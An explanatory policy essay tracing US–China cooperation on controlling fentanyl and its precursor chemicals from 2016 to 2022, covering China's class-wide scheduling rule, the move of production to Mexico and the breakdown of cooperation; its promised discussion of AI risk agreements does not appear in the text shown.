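# US–China cooperation on fentanyl precursors, and what unequal threat means for agreements on AI risk

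## Fentanyl, its precursor chemicals and who bears the harm

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid, a laboratory-made painkiller that acts on the body much as morphine and heroin do. Illicit fentanyl has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans since it began to spread through US drug markets around 2013. Criminal groups in Mexico now make most of it and buy many of the ingredients from firms in China, where few people take the drug. Since 2016 the United States has pressed China to control first fentanyl itself and then the chemicals used to make it. China has sometimes agreed, sometimes refused, and sometimes made its help depend on other issues between the two countries. The two governments now face a related difficulty over artificial intelligence because they weigh some of its risks very differently.

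### The drug and its ingredients

Fentanyl is also a standard medicine. Chemists first synthesised it in 1959, and the United Nations placed it under international control in 1964, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. Because doctors use it as an anaesthetic in surgery and as a painkiller for cancer patients, China tightened its rules on the drug in 2019 without banning it, according to *The fentanyl pipeline and China's role in the US opioid crisis* (Felbab-Brown and Dews, 2024). Chinese hospitals have used fentanyl for half a century. *Synthetic opioids management in Sino–American relations* (Zha) dates its first synthesis in China to 1971 and its medical approval there to 1974.

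Fentanyl is potent in very small amounts. China's licensed companies made just under 85 kilograms of fentanyl-class bulk drug in 2023, and none of the country's exports of the finished medicines went to North America, according to unverified Chinese government figures that Liu (2026) gave to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *China’s Role in America’s Fentanyl Crisis*. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) treats 2 milligrams as a potentially deadly dose, a crude threshold because regular users tolerate far more than novices do. By that measure, a kilogram of pure fentanyl holds half a million deadly doses. Filter's *DEA Annual Report*, an article on the agency's 2025 threat assessment, gives the average purity of street powder as 11.36 percent, down from 19.2 percent a year before. A kilogram of that powder still holds about 57,000 deadly doses. A shipment worth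 smuggling can therefore fit in an ordinary parcel or a corner of a shipping container, which makes it hard for customs officers to find.

Precursors bring in little money, so the big Chinese crime syndicates have mostly left selling them to family firms and lone brokers, according to Felbab-Brown and Dews. These firms can look like any other exporter, with a website, a product list and sales staff.

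Fentanyl-class substances are fentanyl and its analogues, which are close chemical relatives that act in much the same way. By April 2026 the International Narcotics Control Board, an independent expert body that monitors compliance with the UN drug treaties, had counted 183 fentanyl-class substances with no known lawful use. Chemists could in principle make thousands, according to a UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service.

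A precursor is a chemical that a drug maker turns into the drug. Precursors are harder to police than analogues because many of them have lawful uses. Liu points out that the industry that supplies traffickers also supplies makers of medicines, farm chemicals, plastics, textiles and electronics. A police officer who finds a drum of an industrial chemical therefore has to work out who ordered it and why, whereas an analogue is itself contraband.

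### How scheduling works, and how traffickers get round it

Governments control drugs and precursors by scheduling them, which means placing them on a legal list that restricts their production, sale and export. Internationally, a 1961 treaty covers narcotic drugs and a 1988 treaty covers precursors. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of member governments, votes on which substances to add, with advice from the World Health Organization on drugs and the International Narcotics Control Board on precursors. Each state then has to write the decision into its own law, and some take years to do so. The Commission began adding fentanyl precursors in 2017 and had listed seven by May 2026. China finished listing all seven only in mid-2025, when it added 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone.

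An entry on a list of controlled substances usually names a single molecule, so a chemist can get around it by changing one detail. The new molecule has the same effect on the body but is on no list. Officials then have to notice, identify, assess and schedule it, and by then sellers may have moved on again. New substances appear quickly. UN News (2026) reports that authorities identified 755 new psychoactive substances of all kinds in 2024, 118 of them for the first time.

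Class-wide scheduling addresses this problem for finished drugs. The law describes the core structure that makes a molecule a fentanyl and controls everything built around that core, including versions nobody has made yet. China adopted such a rule in May 2019. Felbab-Brown and Dews note that Washington was asking a lot, because China, like most countries, had always scheduled drugs by individual formula and had to change its law.

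This approach is not easily applied to precursors, because a definition wide enough to cover every possible ingredient would also cover chemicals that ordinary factories buy every week. Governments therefore still list precursors mostly one at a time, and traffickers respond by substitution, switching from a controlled chemical, route or supplier to an uncontrolled one. In 2025 the US State Department complained that China had often taken no action against companies selling unlisted precursors. Substitution can also move a trade one step back along the supply chain. After the 2019 rule, Chinese sellers largely stopped shipping finished fentanyl and shipped precursors instead.

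### The agencies

China's National Narcotics Control Commission coordinates drug policy across ministries and publishes an annual report on the country's drug situation. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, carries out investigations. The two overlap heavily. Xinhua's *China records over 40 percent decline in new young drug users* (2026) identifies Wei Xiaojun as both executive deputy director of the commission's office and head of the ministry's narcotics bureau. More recently, the Ministry of Commerce, which also handles trade disputes with Washington, has taken on part of China's drug control. It leads on the export permit list, which since November 2025 has required a licence for certain chemicals bound for the United States, Mexico or Canada.

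The DEA is the main American counterpart. It investigates traffickers, regulates the domestic medical supply of fentanyl and keeps offices in Beijing and Hong Kong. It closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2024. The Office of National Drug Control Policy, part of the White House, writes the national drug strategy and coordinates the agencies that carry it out.

### Deaths in the United States

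The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts fentanyl deaths under "synthetic opioids other than methadone". This category includes a few other drugs, such as tramadol, but fentanyl-class substances account for most of the deaths. The table's final figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (Garnett and Miniño, 2026). Its 2025 figures are provisional estimates, which the CDC adjusts for late reports. The 2025 total comes from the CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), and the synthetic-opioid figure comes from Liu.

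| Year | All overdose deaths | Deaths involving synthetic opioids | Synthetic-opioid share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 105,007 | 72,776 | 69% |
| 2024 | 79,384 | 47,735 | 60% |
| 2025 (provisional) | 69,973 | 38,084 | 54% |

That is close to 160,000 deaths in three years, even though the toll fell throughout. The worst twelve months ran from July 2022 to June 2023, when 77,695 people died. Overdose deaths from all drugs more than doubled from 47,055 in 2014 to 107,941 in 2022. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, puts the latest count, also for all drugs, at nearly 68,000 for the year to March 2026. Researchers disagree about how much of the fall, if any, China's controls explain.

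Of all age groups, Americans aged 35 to 44 had the highest death rate in 2023, at about 61 per 100,000. The rate among American Indians and Alaska Natives of all ages was higher, at 65. Deaths have fallen nationally, but Jennings found 430 counties where they rose in the latest year.

### What worries Beijing

The narcotics commission's latest annual report, 国家禁毒办's *2025年中国毒情形势报告* (2026), counts 658,000 current drug users in China at the end of 2025, fewer than five in every 10,000 people. They include 296,000 methamphetamine users and 178,000 opioid users, a group the report does not break down further. Etomidate, an anaesthetic, was the drug police found most often after methamphetamine. The sharpest rise was in substances that China has not scheduled, especially laughing gas. Police recorded about 92,000 cases of people abusing unscheduled substances, nearly double the 2024 number, and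 seized 1.27 million litres of laughing gas, 84 percent more than the year before. The report does not mention fentanyl. It also gives no figure for overdose deaths, so China's toll cannot be compared directly with the American one.

The previous year's report did mention fentanyl, saying that China had seen no serious abuse of it. According to China Daily, a state newspaper, the national drug laboratory tested urban wastewater and drug users' hair in 2024 and found no large-scale abuse of fentanyl-class substances. Wastewater is better evidence than arrests because it does not depend on whom the police catch, though the same state runs the laboratory and publishes the results.

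Zha, a professor at Peking University, disputes the common assumption that China has no fentanyl problem. Chinese courts have tried people for making and selling fentanyl analogues, and a recent review in a Chinese police journal ranks the drugs among the country's pressing concerns. Zha concedes that data on abuse are scarce. One of the few published counts recorded fourteen cases among drug users in Beijing between 2005 and 2009, and later numbers may be missing only because a different agency began keeping track. The scarcity of data doesn't show that abuse is absent, but China's problem is still far smaller than America's. An epidemic on the American scale would be very hard to miss in wastewater, and nobody, Zha included, suggests that China has one.

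The drugs that do threaten China come mostly from across its southern border. Chinese authorities seized 20.5 tonnes of foreign drugs in 2025, of which 18.7 tonnes came from the Golden Triangle, the drug-producing borderlands of Myanmar, Laos and Thailand. Supply there is growing. The UN drugs office reports record seizures across East and South-East Asia in 2025: 349 tons of methamphetamine, up 48 percent in a year, and 52.5 tons of ketamine, almost three times the 2024 amount (UNODC, 2026). A Chinese narcotics official with a limited number of investigators has obvious reasons to prioritise these drugs over fentanyl precursors shipped across the Pacific.

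### Three kinds of asymmetry

Asymmetric threat perception means that two governments face the same problem but one regards it as far more dangerous to itself. The term can cover three conditions: the harm is unequal, the governments hold different beliefs about how harmful the problem is, or they agree about the harm but give it different political priority. These conditions call for different remedies, because evidence can correct a mistaken belief but does little to sway a government that already accepts the facts and has other priorities.

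The figures leave little doubt that the harm is unequal, but the official record suggests that both governments consider fentanyl dangerous. Beijing does not say that the drug is safe or that Americans are exaggerating the deaths. A foreign ministry statement reprinted with Zha's article expresses sympathy for Americans suffering from the crisis. *Partners needed in war against drugs* (Zhang, 2026), a China Daily column by a drug-policy scholar at Shanghai University, calls it a major public health crisis. China also regulates fentanyl strictly at home, which a government that doubted the danger would be unlikely to do.

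The United States and China disagree about the cause of the fentanyl crisis. China's government argues that the core problem is American demand, and in *Cooperation, not confrontation, crucial in fighting drug menace*, a different Zhang (2025) tells the United States to look inward for the solution. The argument has some merit. Liu, who is no apologist for Beijing, lists overprescription, gaps in treatment and domestic dealing networks among the causes, and notes that the State Department has no evidence of the Chinese government deliberately directing drugs to the United States. The argument is also convenient for China, because blaming American demand leaves China with less to do. We can't tell from public statements how sincerely Chinese officials believe it.

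The two governments give fentanyl very different priority. In early 2025 the White House declared a national emergency over fentanyl and cited the drug as its reason for tariffs on Chinese goods. In December it designated illicit fentanyl and its core precursors as weapons of mass destruction. For Beijing, fentanyl is barely a domestic concern. Felbab-Brown and Dews sum up the Chinese attitude after 2021 as "That's your problem, not ours". Yet Beijing has given the drug considerable attention whenever Washington has pressed the issue. In March 2025, within weeks of the first new tariff, the State Council Information Office published a white paper, *Controlling Fentanyl-Related Substances: China's Contribution* (2025). Beijing treats fentanyl as a major issue in its relations with the United States, but how much priority it gives the issue depends on the state of those relations.

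Britain fought China in the mid-nineteenth-century Opium Wars after Chinese officials tried to stop the opium trade, and by the early twentieth century China had the most extensive drug addiction in the world. Zhang traces China's current zero-tolerance policy to this history, through the 1909 international opium conference in Shanghai and the Communist campaign that all but eliminated drug abuse after 1949. The government takes pride in being the world's toughest drug enforcer, so its low priority for American fentanyl deaths does not come from indifference to drugs. The memory of the opium trade probably also makes American accusations sting more. The House hearing at which Liu testified was titled "Beijing's Poison Pipeline", while Chinese schoolchildren learn about the opium trade with China as the victim.

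China has also faced a drug problem that some other countries did not share. Ketamine abuse rose steeply there in the 1990s, and Beijing spent a decade asking the UN to place the drug under its strictest controls. But ketamine is a useful anaesthetic, and governments without China's abuse problem had good reason to keep it easy to obtain. Zha records that the proposal failed in 2015, a year before fentanyl became the leading cause of overdose deaths in the United States.

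## How China came to control all fentanyl drugs, 2016 to 2019

In 2016 Americans could order fentanyl online from vendors in China and receive it by mail. Investigators for a US Senate subcommittee contacted such vendors and found that they preferred to be paid in bitcoin, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese sellers exploit US Postal Service to distribute opioids*. The investigators linked online sellers to seven deaths and 18 drug arrests in the United States. One Michigan man wired $200 in November 2016 and received a package the next month from someone the investigators identified as a distributor in Pennsylvania. He died a day later of an overdose that involved a chemical similar to fentanyl.

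The parcels were small and held highly pure powder. Senders mislabelled them and passed them through several freight forwarders, and buyers in the United States, Canada and Mexico mixed the powder with heroin or pressed it into pills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Illicit Fentanyl, China's Role, and U.S. Foreign Policy Options* (2018). Many sellers broke no Chinese law because China had not yet listed the variant they sold. American officials therefore wanted China to list more variants more quickly.

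### Listing one substance at a time

China already controlled 13 fentanyl-class substances through its 2013 list of narcotics. In October 2015 it introduced rules for drugs with no medical use, which forbid anyone to make, sell, transport, use, store, import or export a substance on a supplementary list, according to Yicai Global's *China to Control All Types of Fentanyl*. China added six more fentanyls to that list the same month.

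China did not control carfentanil, a veterinary drug about 10,000 times as potent as morphine, until 1 March 2017. Before then, Associated Press reporters had found several Chinese sellers willing to ship it. China began controlling furanylfentanyl, acrylfentanyl and valerylfentanyl on the same date. Chinese and American officials had spent the previous months meeting regularly and exchanging laboratory data, trafficking trends and drug samples, according to the DEA's *China Announces Scheduling Controls Of Carfentanil And Other Fentanyl Compounds*.

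China next controlled two precursors, NPP and 4-ANPP, the chemicals closest to finished fentanyl on the usual production routes. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs listed both in March 2017, and China's controls took effect on 1 February 2018, according to the DEA's *China Announces Scheduling Controls On Two Fentanyl Precursor Chemicals*. A Chinese company now needs approval from its provincial government to make or sell either chemical, and the provincial police must approve each purchase. Traffickers responded by switching to other precursors, such as 4-AP, that no international rule yet covered, the Congressional Research Service (2021) reported.

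The running totals below follow the count that the State Council Information Office gave in its 2025 white paper.

| Date | What China controlled | Fentanyl-class substances listed by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 13 substances on the main narcotics list | 13 |
| October 2015 | Acetylfentanyl and five others | 19 |
| March 2017 | Carfentanil, furanylfentanyl, acrylfentanyl, valerylfentanyl | 23 |
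| February 2018 | The precursors NPP and 4-ANPP | 23 |
| September 2018 | Tetrahydrofuranylfentanyl, 4-fluoroisobutyrfentanyl | 25 |
| May 2019 | Every substance that fits the class definition | No fixed number |

American officials had some reason to think these listings worked. In January 2018 a DEA official told the Senate that seizure data showed an "immediate effect" on the supply of the drugs China had controlled. The journalist Westhoff (2019), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, added that US seizures of a chemical fell soon after China scheduled it, but not after American or international scheduling. He attributed this to the makers, many of which were registered companies that followed the letter of Chinese law and dropped a product once it became illegal.

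### The pledge in Buenos Aires

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met over dinner in Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018, during a trade war. Afterwards the White House announced that Xi, "in a wonderful humanitarian gesture", had agreed to designate fentanyl as a controlled substance. China had already controlled fentanyl itself for years. In a statement quoted by WPTV, an American television station, China's foreign ministry said more precisely that the country had decided to schedule "the entire category of fentanyl-type substances" and to start revising the relevant laws. The ministry gave no timetable.

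In the same announcement, the White House said that Trump would leave the tariff on $200 billion of Chinese goods at 10 percent on 1 January instead of raising it to 25 percent. Negotiators would have 90 days to settle disputes over technology transfer, intellectual property and other matters. China also promised to buy a "very substantial" amount of American goods, so it is impossible to tell how much, if at all, the fentanyl pledge contributed to the truce.

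American officials then linked fentanyl to trade more openly. Robert Lighthizer, the US Trade Representative, said he hoped to include China's fentanyl commitments in any agreement to end the trade war, according to Dawn's *China expands curbs on fentanyl, blames US for its abuse*. This is issue linkage, which means making cooperation on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another.

### What the class definition changed

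On 1 April 2019 China's police ministry, health commission and medicines regulator jointly announced class-wide scheduling. The rule took effect on 1 May.

The definition starts from the structure of fentanyl. At the centre of the molecule is a piperidine ring, made of five carbon atoms and one nitrogen. A phenethyl group hangs from the ring's nitrogen. On the opposite side of the ring sits a second nitrogen atom, which carries a phenyl ring and a short chain called a propionyl group. According to UNODC's *Announcement to place all fentanyl-related substances under national control* (2019), the rule covers any substance that differs from fentanyl in one or more of these ways:

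- it has a different acyl group (the chemical family to which propionyl belongs) in place of the propionyl;
- it has a different single aromatic ring in place of the phenyl;
- it has certain additions to the central ring, such as an ester, a hydroxyl or a halogen;
- it has any other group, except a lone hydrogen atom, in place of the phenethyl.

Acetylfentanyl, furanylfentanyl and acrylfentanyl are fentanyl with a different acyl group, and carfentanil is fentanyl with an ester on the central ring. If the definition had existed in 2015, China would not have needed to list any of them by name. The older listings stayed in force alongside the new rule, and the licensed medicines remained under their own system of controls.

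To prove that a drug was controlled, a prosecutor now had only to show that its structure fitted the definition, instead of finding its name on the list. The maximum penalty for trafficking is death.

Using the new power took longer. Zhang and Wang (2019) reported in *China, US join hands to fight fentanyl* that at the end of April the police ministry, the top court and the top prosecutor's office were still writing the rules for filing, charging and sentencing fentanyl cases. Courts also needed a way to compare equal weights of different fentanyls. The national narcotics laboratory tested the addictiveness and toxicity of 25 fentanyls relative to heroin, and the authorities published a conversion table based on the results.

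Bryce Pardo, a drug policy researcher at Rand, doubted that China could enforce the rule. He told NPR that the country had too few inspectors and that officers would have to take samples from a factory and have them analysed (WJCT, *China To Close Loophole On Fentanyl After U.S. Calls For Opioid Action*). The Chinese government seems to have recognised the problem of analysing samples. It began building five regional narcotics laboratories in 2019 and had opened them by June 2021.

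### What the rule left out

The definition's exception for hydrogen matters in practice because it leaves out norfentanyl, a precursor that has a hydrogen atom in place of fentanyl's phenethyl group. 4-ANPP also falls outside the definition because it has no acyl group. The new rule applied to finished drugs and left their ingredients to China's separate list of precursors, where NPP and 4-ANPP were still the only two chemicals specific to fentanyl.

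In July 2019 Westhoff told the commission, which advises the US Congress, that the DEA knew of 16 chemicals from which people could make fentanyl. Fourteen of these were uncontrolled in China, the United States and everywhere else, which weakens any complaint that China alone was slow to act. Westhoff thought that controlling precursors might achieve more than controlling analogues. Making fentanyl from scratch takes a trained chemist, but making it from a late-stage precursor is fairly simple.

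His main example was Yuancheng Group, a company in Wuhan that sold fentanyl precursors around the world. When China banned one, the company stopped selling it and promoted others. Its sales staff offered to disguise shipments to the United States as banana snacks or dog food. The company also had official status as a high-technology company, which made it eligible for tax breaks, and its chief executive said it received export tax rebates.

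The rebates meant that one part of the Chinese state was subsidising exporters whose trade another part had promised to curb. Westhoff concluded that China was not acting in good faith, but the evidence doesn't quite support that. The rebates covered thousands of chemicals, and Westhoff himself said it was unclear how much the central government knew about where the money went.

### Two accounts of the decision

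American officials presented the class rule as something they had won. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution told NPR that the two governments had been negotiating over drug controls since the Obama years. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Sessions Applauds China for Restricting Two Fentanyl Precursors*, Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, said that he and Trump had "repeatedly" raised the subject with China. When the rule came, James Carroll, director of the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy, said in the office's *Statement by Director of National Drug Control Policy James Carroll* (2019) that it was "critical" that China follow through and crack down on producers.

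Chinese officials have presented the rule as a contribution to the world. Liu Yuejin, a vice commissioner of the National Narcotics Control Commission, told reporters on 1 April that it would "contribute to global drug control with China's wisdom and power", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs, keeping promise to Trump*. In the 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office describes the harm within China as limited and the rule as a precaution taken in response to international concern. It also claims that China was the first country to control the whole class, though it acknowledges that other countries had generic and temporary controls, which it considers weaker.

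These accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem. Liu Yuejin himself said of American concern about variants that "it has all been resolved", according to BSS's *China lists fentanyl as controlled substance in US gesture* (2019), which suggests that the measure had something to do with the United States. Felbab-Brown suggested that China was looking for an area in which it could still cooperate with Washington during the trade war, and that it disliked the embarrassment of being called a source of drugs.

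The evidence gives less support to Beijing's position on where the fentanyl came from. Liu Yuejin conceded that criminals had mailed the drug to America but called the amount "extremely limited" and said China could not be the main source. The Congressional Research Service (2022) identifies China as the primary source of US-bound illicit fentanyl in the years just before 2019, and reports that direct shipments largely stopped after the class rule. That decline also suggests that the earlier shipments were larger than Liu claimed.

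### What each side got

The United States had asked China to control more than the fentanyl class. Lighthizer and others wanted it to control all synthetic opioids, their analogues and their precursors, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Conduit Street's *China Bans All Fentanyl Variants to Help Stem Tide of Drugs* (2019). An opioid with a different core structure, such as U-47700, still needed its own entry on China's list. China had added U-47700 in July 2017.

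China had been more willing to share information about mail. A US customs official testified that by May 2018 China's postal service was sending advance electronic data on more than 98 percent of parcels bound for the United States, which helped inspectors choose which ones to open.

China did not hand over suspects. In 2017 and 2018, American prosecutors indicted the alleged heads of three Chinese trafficking networks, including Yan Xiaobing of Wuhan. The Justice Department credited China with helping to investigate, but everyone charged was still at large in December 2018. Westhoff reported that China had refused to extradite Yan. Liu Yuejin complained that the United States had brought the indictments without telling China first. He also said that China had found no breach of its own laws and that the Americans had supplied no evidence of one.

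In return, Beijing got a postponed tariff increase and some public goodwill, but neither lasted long. Trump had said the new controls could be "a game changer", but in August 2019, three months after they took effect, he attacked Xi for failing to do more.

### The Xingtai case

Police cooperation reached its high point in a courtroom in Xingtai, Hebei province, on 7 November 2019. The case began in August 2017, when a defendant cooperating with US Homeland Security investigators in New Orleans gave them the contact details of a Chinese online vendor called "Diana". In September the Americans passed the information to China's narcotics police, who connected it to an employee of a biochemical company in Xingtai and then to the company's supplier, Liu Yong, who had been running a laboratory in Changzhou since May. On 6 November 2017 the Americans wired a payment to the company, and Chinese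 police began their raids, according to Inquirer News' *9 sentenced in China for fentanyl production, trafficking* (2019).

They arrested more than 20 people and seized 11.9 kilograms of fentanyl, more than the 9.89 kilograms that China's licensed manufacturers made for medical use in all of 2023. The court gave Liu Yong a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which almost always becomes life imprisonment. It sentenced two others to life and six to terms between six months and ten years.

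Courthouse News' *China Sentences 9 Fentanyl Dealers After US Tip* (2019) reported that Chinese police identified more than 50 US residents who had tried to buy from the group. Those leads led to over 25 American investigations and three major arrests in New York and Oregon. Chinese officials said they were using American intelligence to pursue two more networks but would not discuss them.

In the Office of National Drug Control Policy's *ONDCP Statement on Chinese Prosecution and Sentencing of Fentanyl Traffickers and Producers*, Carroll called the verdicts "a direct result of President Trump's strong leadership" and a step in carrying out Xi's pledge. The second claim does not fit the dates well, because Chinese police raided the group a year before the Buenos Aires dinner and 18 months before the class rule, and trafficking fentanyl itself was already illegal. The investigation depended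 on a good tip and on the willingness of two police forces to cooperate. Carroll had visited Beijing that September and obtained promises of regular meetings, quicker responses to leads and more joint investigations. At the Xingtai press conference, Yu Haibin, a senior Chinese narcotics official, said that drug crime was a matter of human life and "should not be related with the trade war or other political reasons".

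## Production moves to Mexico and cooperation stops, 2019 to 2023

By the time the Xingtai court sentenced Liu Yong, the mail-order trade he had worked in was nearly over. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Illicit Fentanyl And China's Role* (Barrios and Senger, 2026), Chinese sources accounted for 97 percent of the high-purity fentanyl that American officers seized from inbound shipments in 2016 and 2017. After the class-wide rule of 2019, officers found almost none arriving directly from China.

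The decline began before the rule took effect. *China and Synthetic Drugs Control* (Felbab-Brown, 2022), a Brookings report that draws on 94 interviews with officials and other experts, estimates that direct mail shipments fell by about 90 percent from 2018 to 2019. A 2018 US law contributed by requiring the US Postal Service to obtain advance electronic data on every package from China, and China complied. Chinese ministries also spent 2019 warning the industry about the coming controls. They seem to have largely dropped this campaign when relations with Washington worsened in 2020 and 2021, but the direct trade did not recover.

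By then sellers had a safer product. In early 2019 analysts at C4ADS, an American research group that tracked sellers' advertisements, could easily find finished fentanyl for sale on ordinary websites. After May most of these offers moved to the dark web, which users can reach only with special software. Even there, vendors told buyers that fentanyl had become hard to get, and often suggested an unlisted precursor or an opioid from another chemical family instead.

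Mexican groups took over the manufacturing. In March 2021 Matthew Donahue, a senior DEA official, said Chinese traffickers had virtually stopped making fentanyl analogues and were sending Mexico an "unlimited and endless supply of precursor chemicals". The change suited the Chinese sellers, who could now sell chemicals that were often legal in China and no longer had to get a drug past American customs. In testimony published by Brookings (2024), Felbab-Brown put the total value of the precursors at probably no more than tens of millions of dollars. The sum is small enough that cartels sometimes pay in wildlife, including the swim bladders of the totoaba, a protected Mexican fish that fetches high prices in China.

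The change of route did not make Americans safer. In the year to September 2021, when direct shipments from China had almost stopped, 104,288 Americans died of drug overdoses, a record at the time.

### From listed to unlisted chemicals

More than a year after China controlled the precursors NPP and 4-ANPP, the US State Department reported that over half of the world's suppliers of the two chemicals were still there. Sellers gradually switched to other precursors, above all 4-AP. Mexican authorities reported growing seizures of 4-AP in 2020, and Mexico controlled it in May 2021. China had not, so a Chinese company could lawfully sell 4-AP that became contraband on arrival in Mexico.

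Traffickers also turned to pre-precursors, chemicals from an earlier stage of production. Most of these are dual-use, meaning that ordinary industry needs them too. Making fentanyl from pre-precursors takes more chemistry, and Mexican groups recruited students and graduates from universities in Michoacán and Mexico City to do it. Governments could not keep up, because adding a single substance to the international lists often takes 12 to 18 months. Several drug policy officials told Felbab-Brown in late 2021 that they expected China to control 4-AP soon and traffickers to replace it quickly when that happened.

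The quantities are small enough to go unnoticed in ordinary trade. A congressional commission estimated that 3 to 5 tonnes of pure fentanyl would meet American demand for illicit opioids for a year. By comparison, Americans consumed about 47 tonnes of heroin and 145 tonnes of cocaine in 2016. Customs services worldwide inspect perhaps 2 percent of sea containers or fewer.

Many of the sellers, though, were easy to find. C4ADS compiled a database of 103 synthetic drug suppliers and found that 65 percent had companies registered in mainland China or Hong Kong. In December 2021 Chinese sellers appeared to have thousands of Spanish-language advertisements online. Some promised to "clear customs in Mexico" and offered fentanyl precursors together with methamphetamine precursors and the powders that dealers use to dilute cocaine, a combination that a lawful manufacturer would be unlikely to want.

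### Why enforcement inside China was weak

China has between 160,000 and 400,000 companies that make or distribute chemicals, according to Felbab-Brown's *China and synthetic drugs* (Brookings, 2022). The wide range suggests that no one can see the industry clearly. Many of the companies operate without approval or behind shell companies. China does not publish its number of inspectors, but Felbab-Brown puts it in the hundreds or low thousands and believes it has fallen. With 2,000 inspectors, each would have at least 80 companies to watch. The police team that specialises in precursors is very small.

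Responsibility is also divided. In his testimony to the US-China commission, Westhoff (2019) counted at least eight agencies with some authority over chemicals. Beijing writes the rules, but enforcement often falls to regional offices that may not understand them or may have other interests. Westhoff also described "shadow factories", clean premises that companies show to inspectors while making their drugs elsewhere.

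Those other interests are mainly economic. Local officials win promotion by creating jobs and growth, and Katherine Tobin, a former member of the commission, told Westhoff that regulators had probably "chosen to look the other way". This explains the light supervision of the industry as a whole better than it explains the survival of the precursor trade. Felbab-Brown points out that fentanyl earns the industry very little and that most of the offenders are small or medium-sized businesses. Powerful companies' only reason to protect them is that a serious search for precursor sellers would bring inspectors into everyone's factories. A county official would lose little by closing one broker, but more by carrying out the search needed to find one.

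Even a successful inspection might not lead to a trial. Selling a listed precursor illegally often brings only an administrative penalty, such as confiscation, and selling an unlisted one breaks no drug law. Chinese police told foreign journalists that they could not act against sales of unlisted precursors but would contact the exporters and warn them of legal trouble abroad. Such a warning probably has some effect, but how often the police give one is unknown. In June 2021 China Daily reported that the government had asked 55 internet and logistics companies to sign a pledge to help fight drugs.

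Beijing defended this position on principle. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, argued in Semafor's *Inside the U.S.-China feud over fentanyl* (2023) that steel can be used to make both cars and guns, and "you cannot ban steel just because you ban firearms". Qin Gang, then China's ambassador to the United States, had made the same comparison in a September 2022 interview republished by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022). He said that importing countries, not exporters, must ensure that goods are used lawfully. The United States wanted "know your customer" rules, which require sellers to check who their buyers are and what they plan to do with the goods. Qin replied that such rules went far beyond China's UN obligations and that an exporter could not thoroughly verify a client in another country. He added that neither Mexico nor the United States had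 given China evidence that its chemicals were reaching Mexican fentanyl makers, and he dismissed the idea that China was taking revenge for the Opium Wars as fantasy.

Washington was asking China to monitor who bought the chemicals, much as many countries already require banks to monitor their customers. The comparison with steel would be a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't answer that request. Felbab-Brown argued, in remarks reported by VOA, an American public broadcaster, that Beijing could track the shipments much more closely if it chose to, since some companies were openly courting cartels.

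China's record on methamphetamine supports her. For years, when its neighbours complained about methamphetamine precursors, Beijing gave the same answer, that it could not act against unlisted chemicals. Then use of the drug grew within China, and the authorities began monitoring and intercepting even some unlisted precursors. Beijing could evidently get round the legal obstacle when Chinese people were taking the drug. The results were still modest. Traffickers in South-East Asia switched to other chemicals, and production there kept growing.

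Weak drug control also does not prove hostility to the United States. India is a partner that Washington courts as a counterweight to China, yet several officials told Felbab-Brown that India's drug laws and enforcement were well below China's standard. The officials added that China had controlled many more precursors than any country except the United States.

As proof of success, Qin said that China had opened no criminal cases over the manufacture, trafficking or smuggling of fentanyl-class substances since the class-wide rule. The lack of cases could mean that the trade had vanished or that the police had stopped looking for it. Foreign officials whom Felbab-Brown interviewed could not name a prosecution under the 2019 rule either, but they called China a "black hole" for information about its policing, so their answers are only weak evidence that there were none.

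### The forensic institute

On 22 May 2020 the US government put a Chinese police laboratory, the Ministry of Public Security's Institute of Forensic Science, on a trade blacklist for reasons unrelated to drugs. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department to Add Nine Chinese Entities Related to Human Rights Abuses* accuses the institute and eight companies of complicity in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in north-western China. The blacklist, called the Entity List, restricts exports of American goods and technology to the organisations on it.

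Qin said the institute was essential to China's work on fentanyl and that the decision had come as a shock. Chinese officials say the United States also sanctioned the National Narcotics Laboratory, but the Commerce Department's announcement names only the institute and the companies. According to a foreign ministry document quoted by the state newspaper Global Times (2023), the listing "seriously hindered" China's monitoring of fentanyl.

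There is probably some truth in that. Zha, the Peking University professor, recalled in the South China Morning Post that a foreign ministry spokesman said in 2018 that the spectrometers China needed to identify new drugs came mainly from American manufacturers. But the damage cannot have been crippling, because China had all five of its new regional narcotics laboratories open by June 2021.

The damage to relations was greater. American officials told Semafor that China's cooperation on drugs began to deteriorate severely after the listing. Cooperation was already poor, and Felbab-Brown dates China's failure to act on American indictments and tips to 2018, two years before the listing. In August 2019, after China had declined to act against Fujing Zheng and his father, the US Treasury sanctioned them, accusing them of running a network that sold fentanyl and other drugs in the United States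 and 24 other countries. Both were still free when Felbab-Brown wrote in 2022. A drug policy official in South-East Asia told her that when the United States seized a shipment and sent China the paperwork, Chinese police did investigate, but slowly.

The listing also came during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when American leaders were blaming China for the outbreak, so it is hard to tell how much harm each quarrel did. For some years the DEA had worked well with China's narcotics commission even while the US Justice Department and the Chinese police ministry were on terrible terms. By 2021 that relationship between the DEA and the commission was deteriorating too. The two countries' joint working groups on drugs still exchanged general information, but little that could lead to an arrest.

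### Rival demands, then suspension

The two governments tried to negotiate. In Washington on 12 November 2021, the Biden administration asked China to monitor the production and sale of precursors more aggressively, track their end users, and adopt an international coding system that would make shipments easier to trace. China responded in Beijing on 28 March 2022 by asking the United States to lift sanctions on China's police institute and narcotics laboratory, criticize China less in public, and permanently control the whole fentanyl class, as China had done. The last request put Washington in an awkward position, because it was pressing China to go further while its own class-wide controls were temporary and Congress had to keep renewing them.

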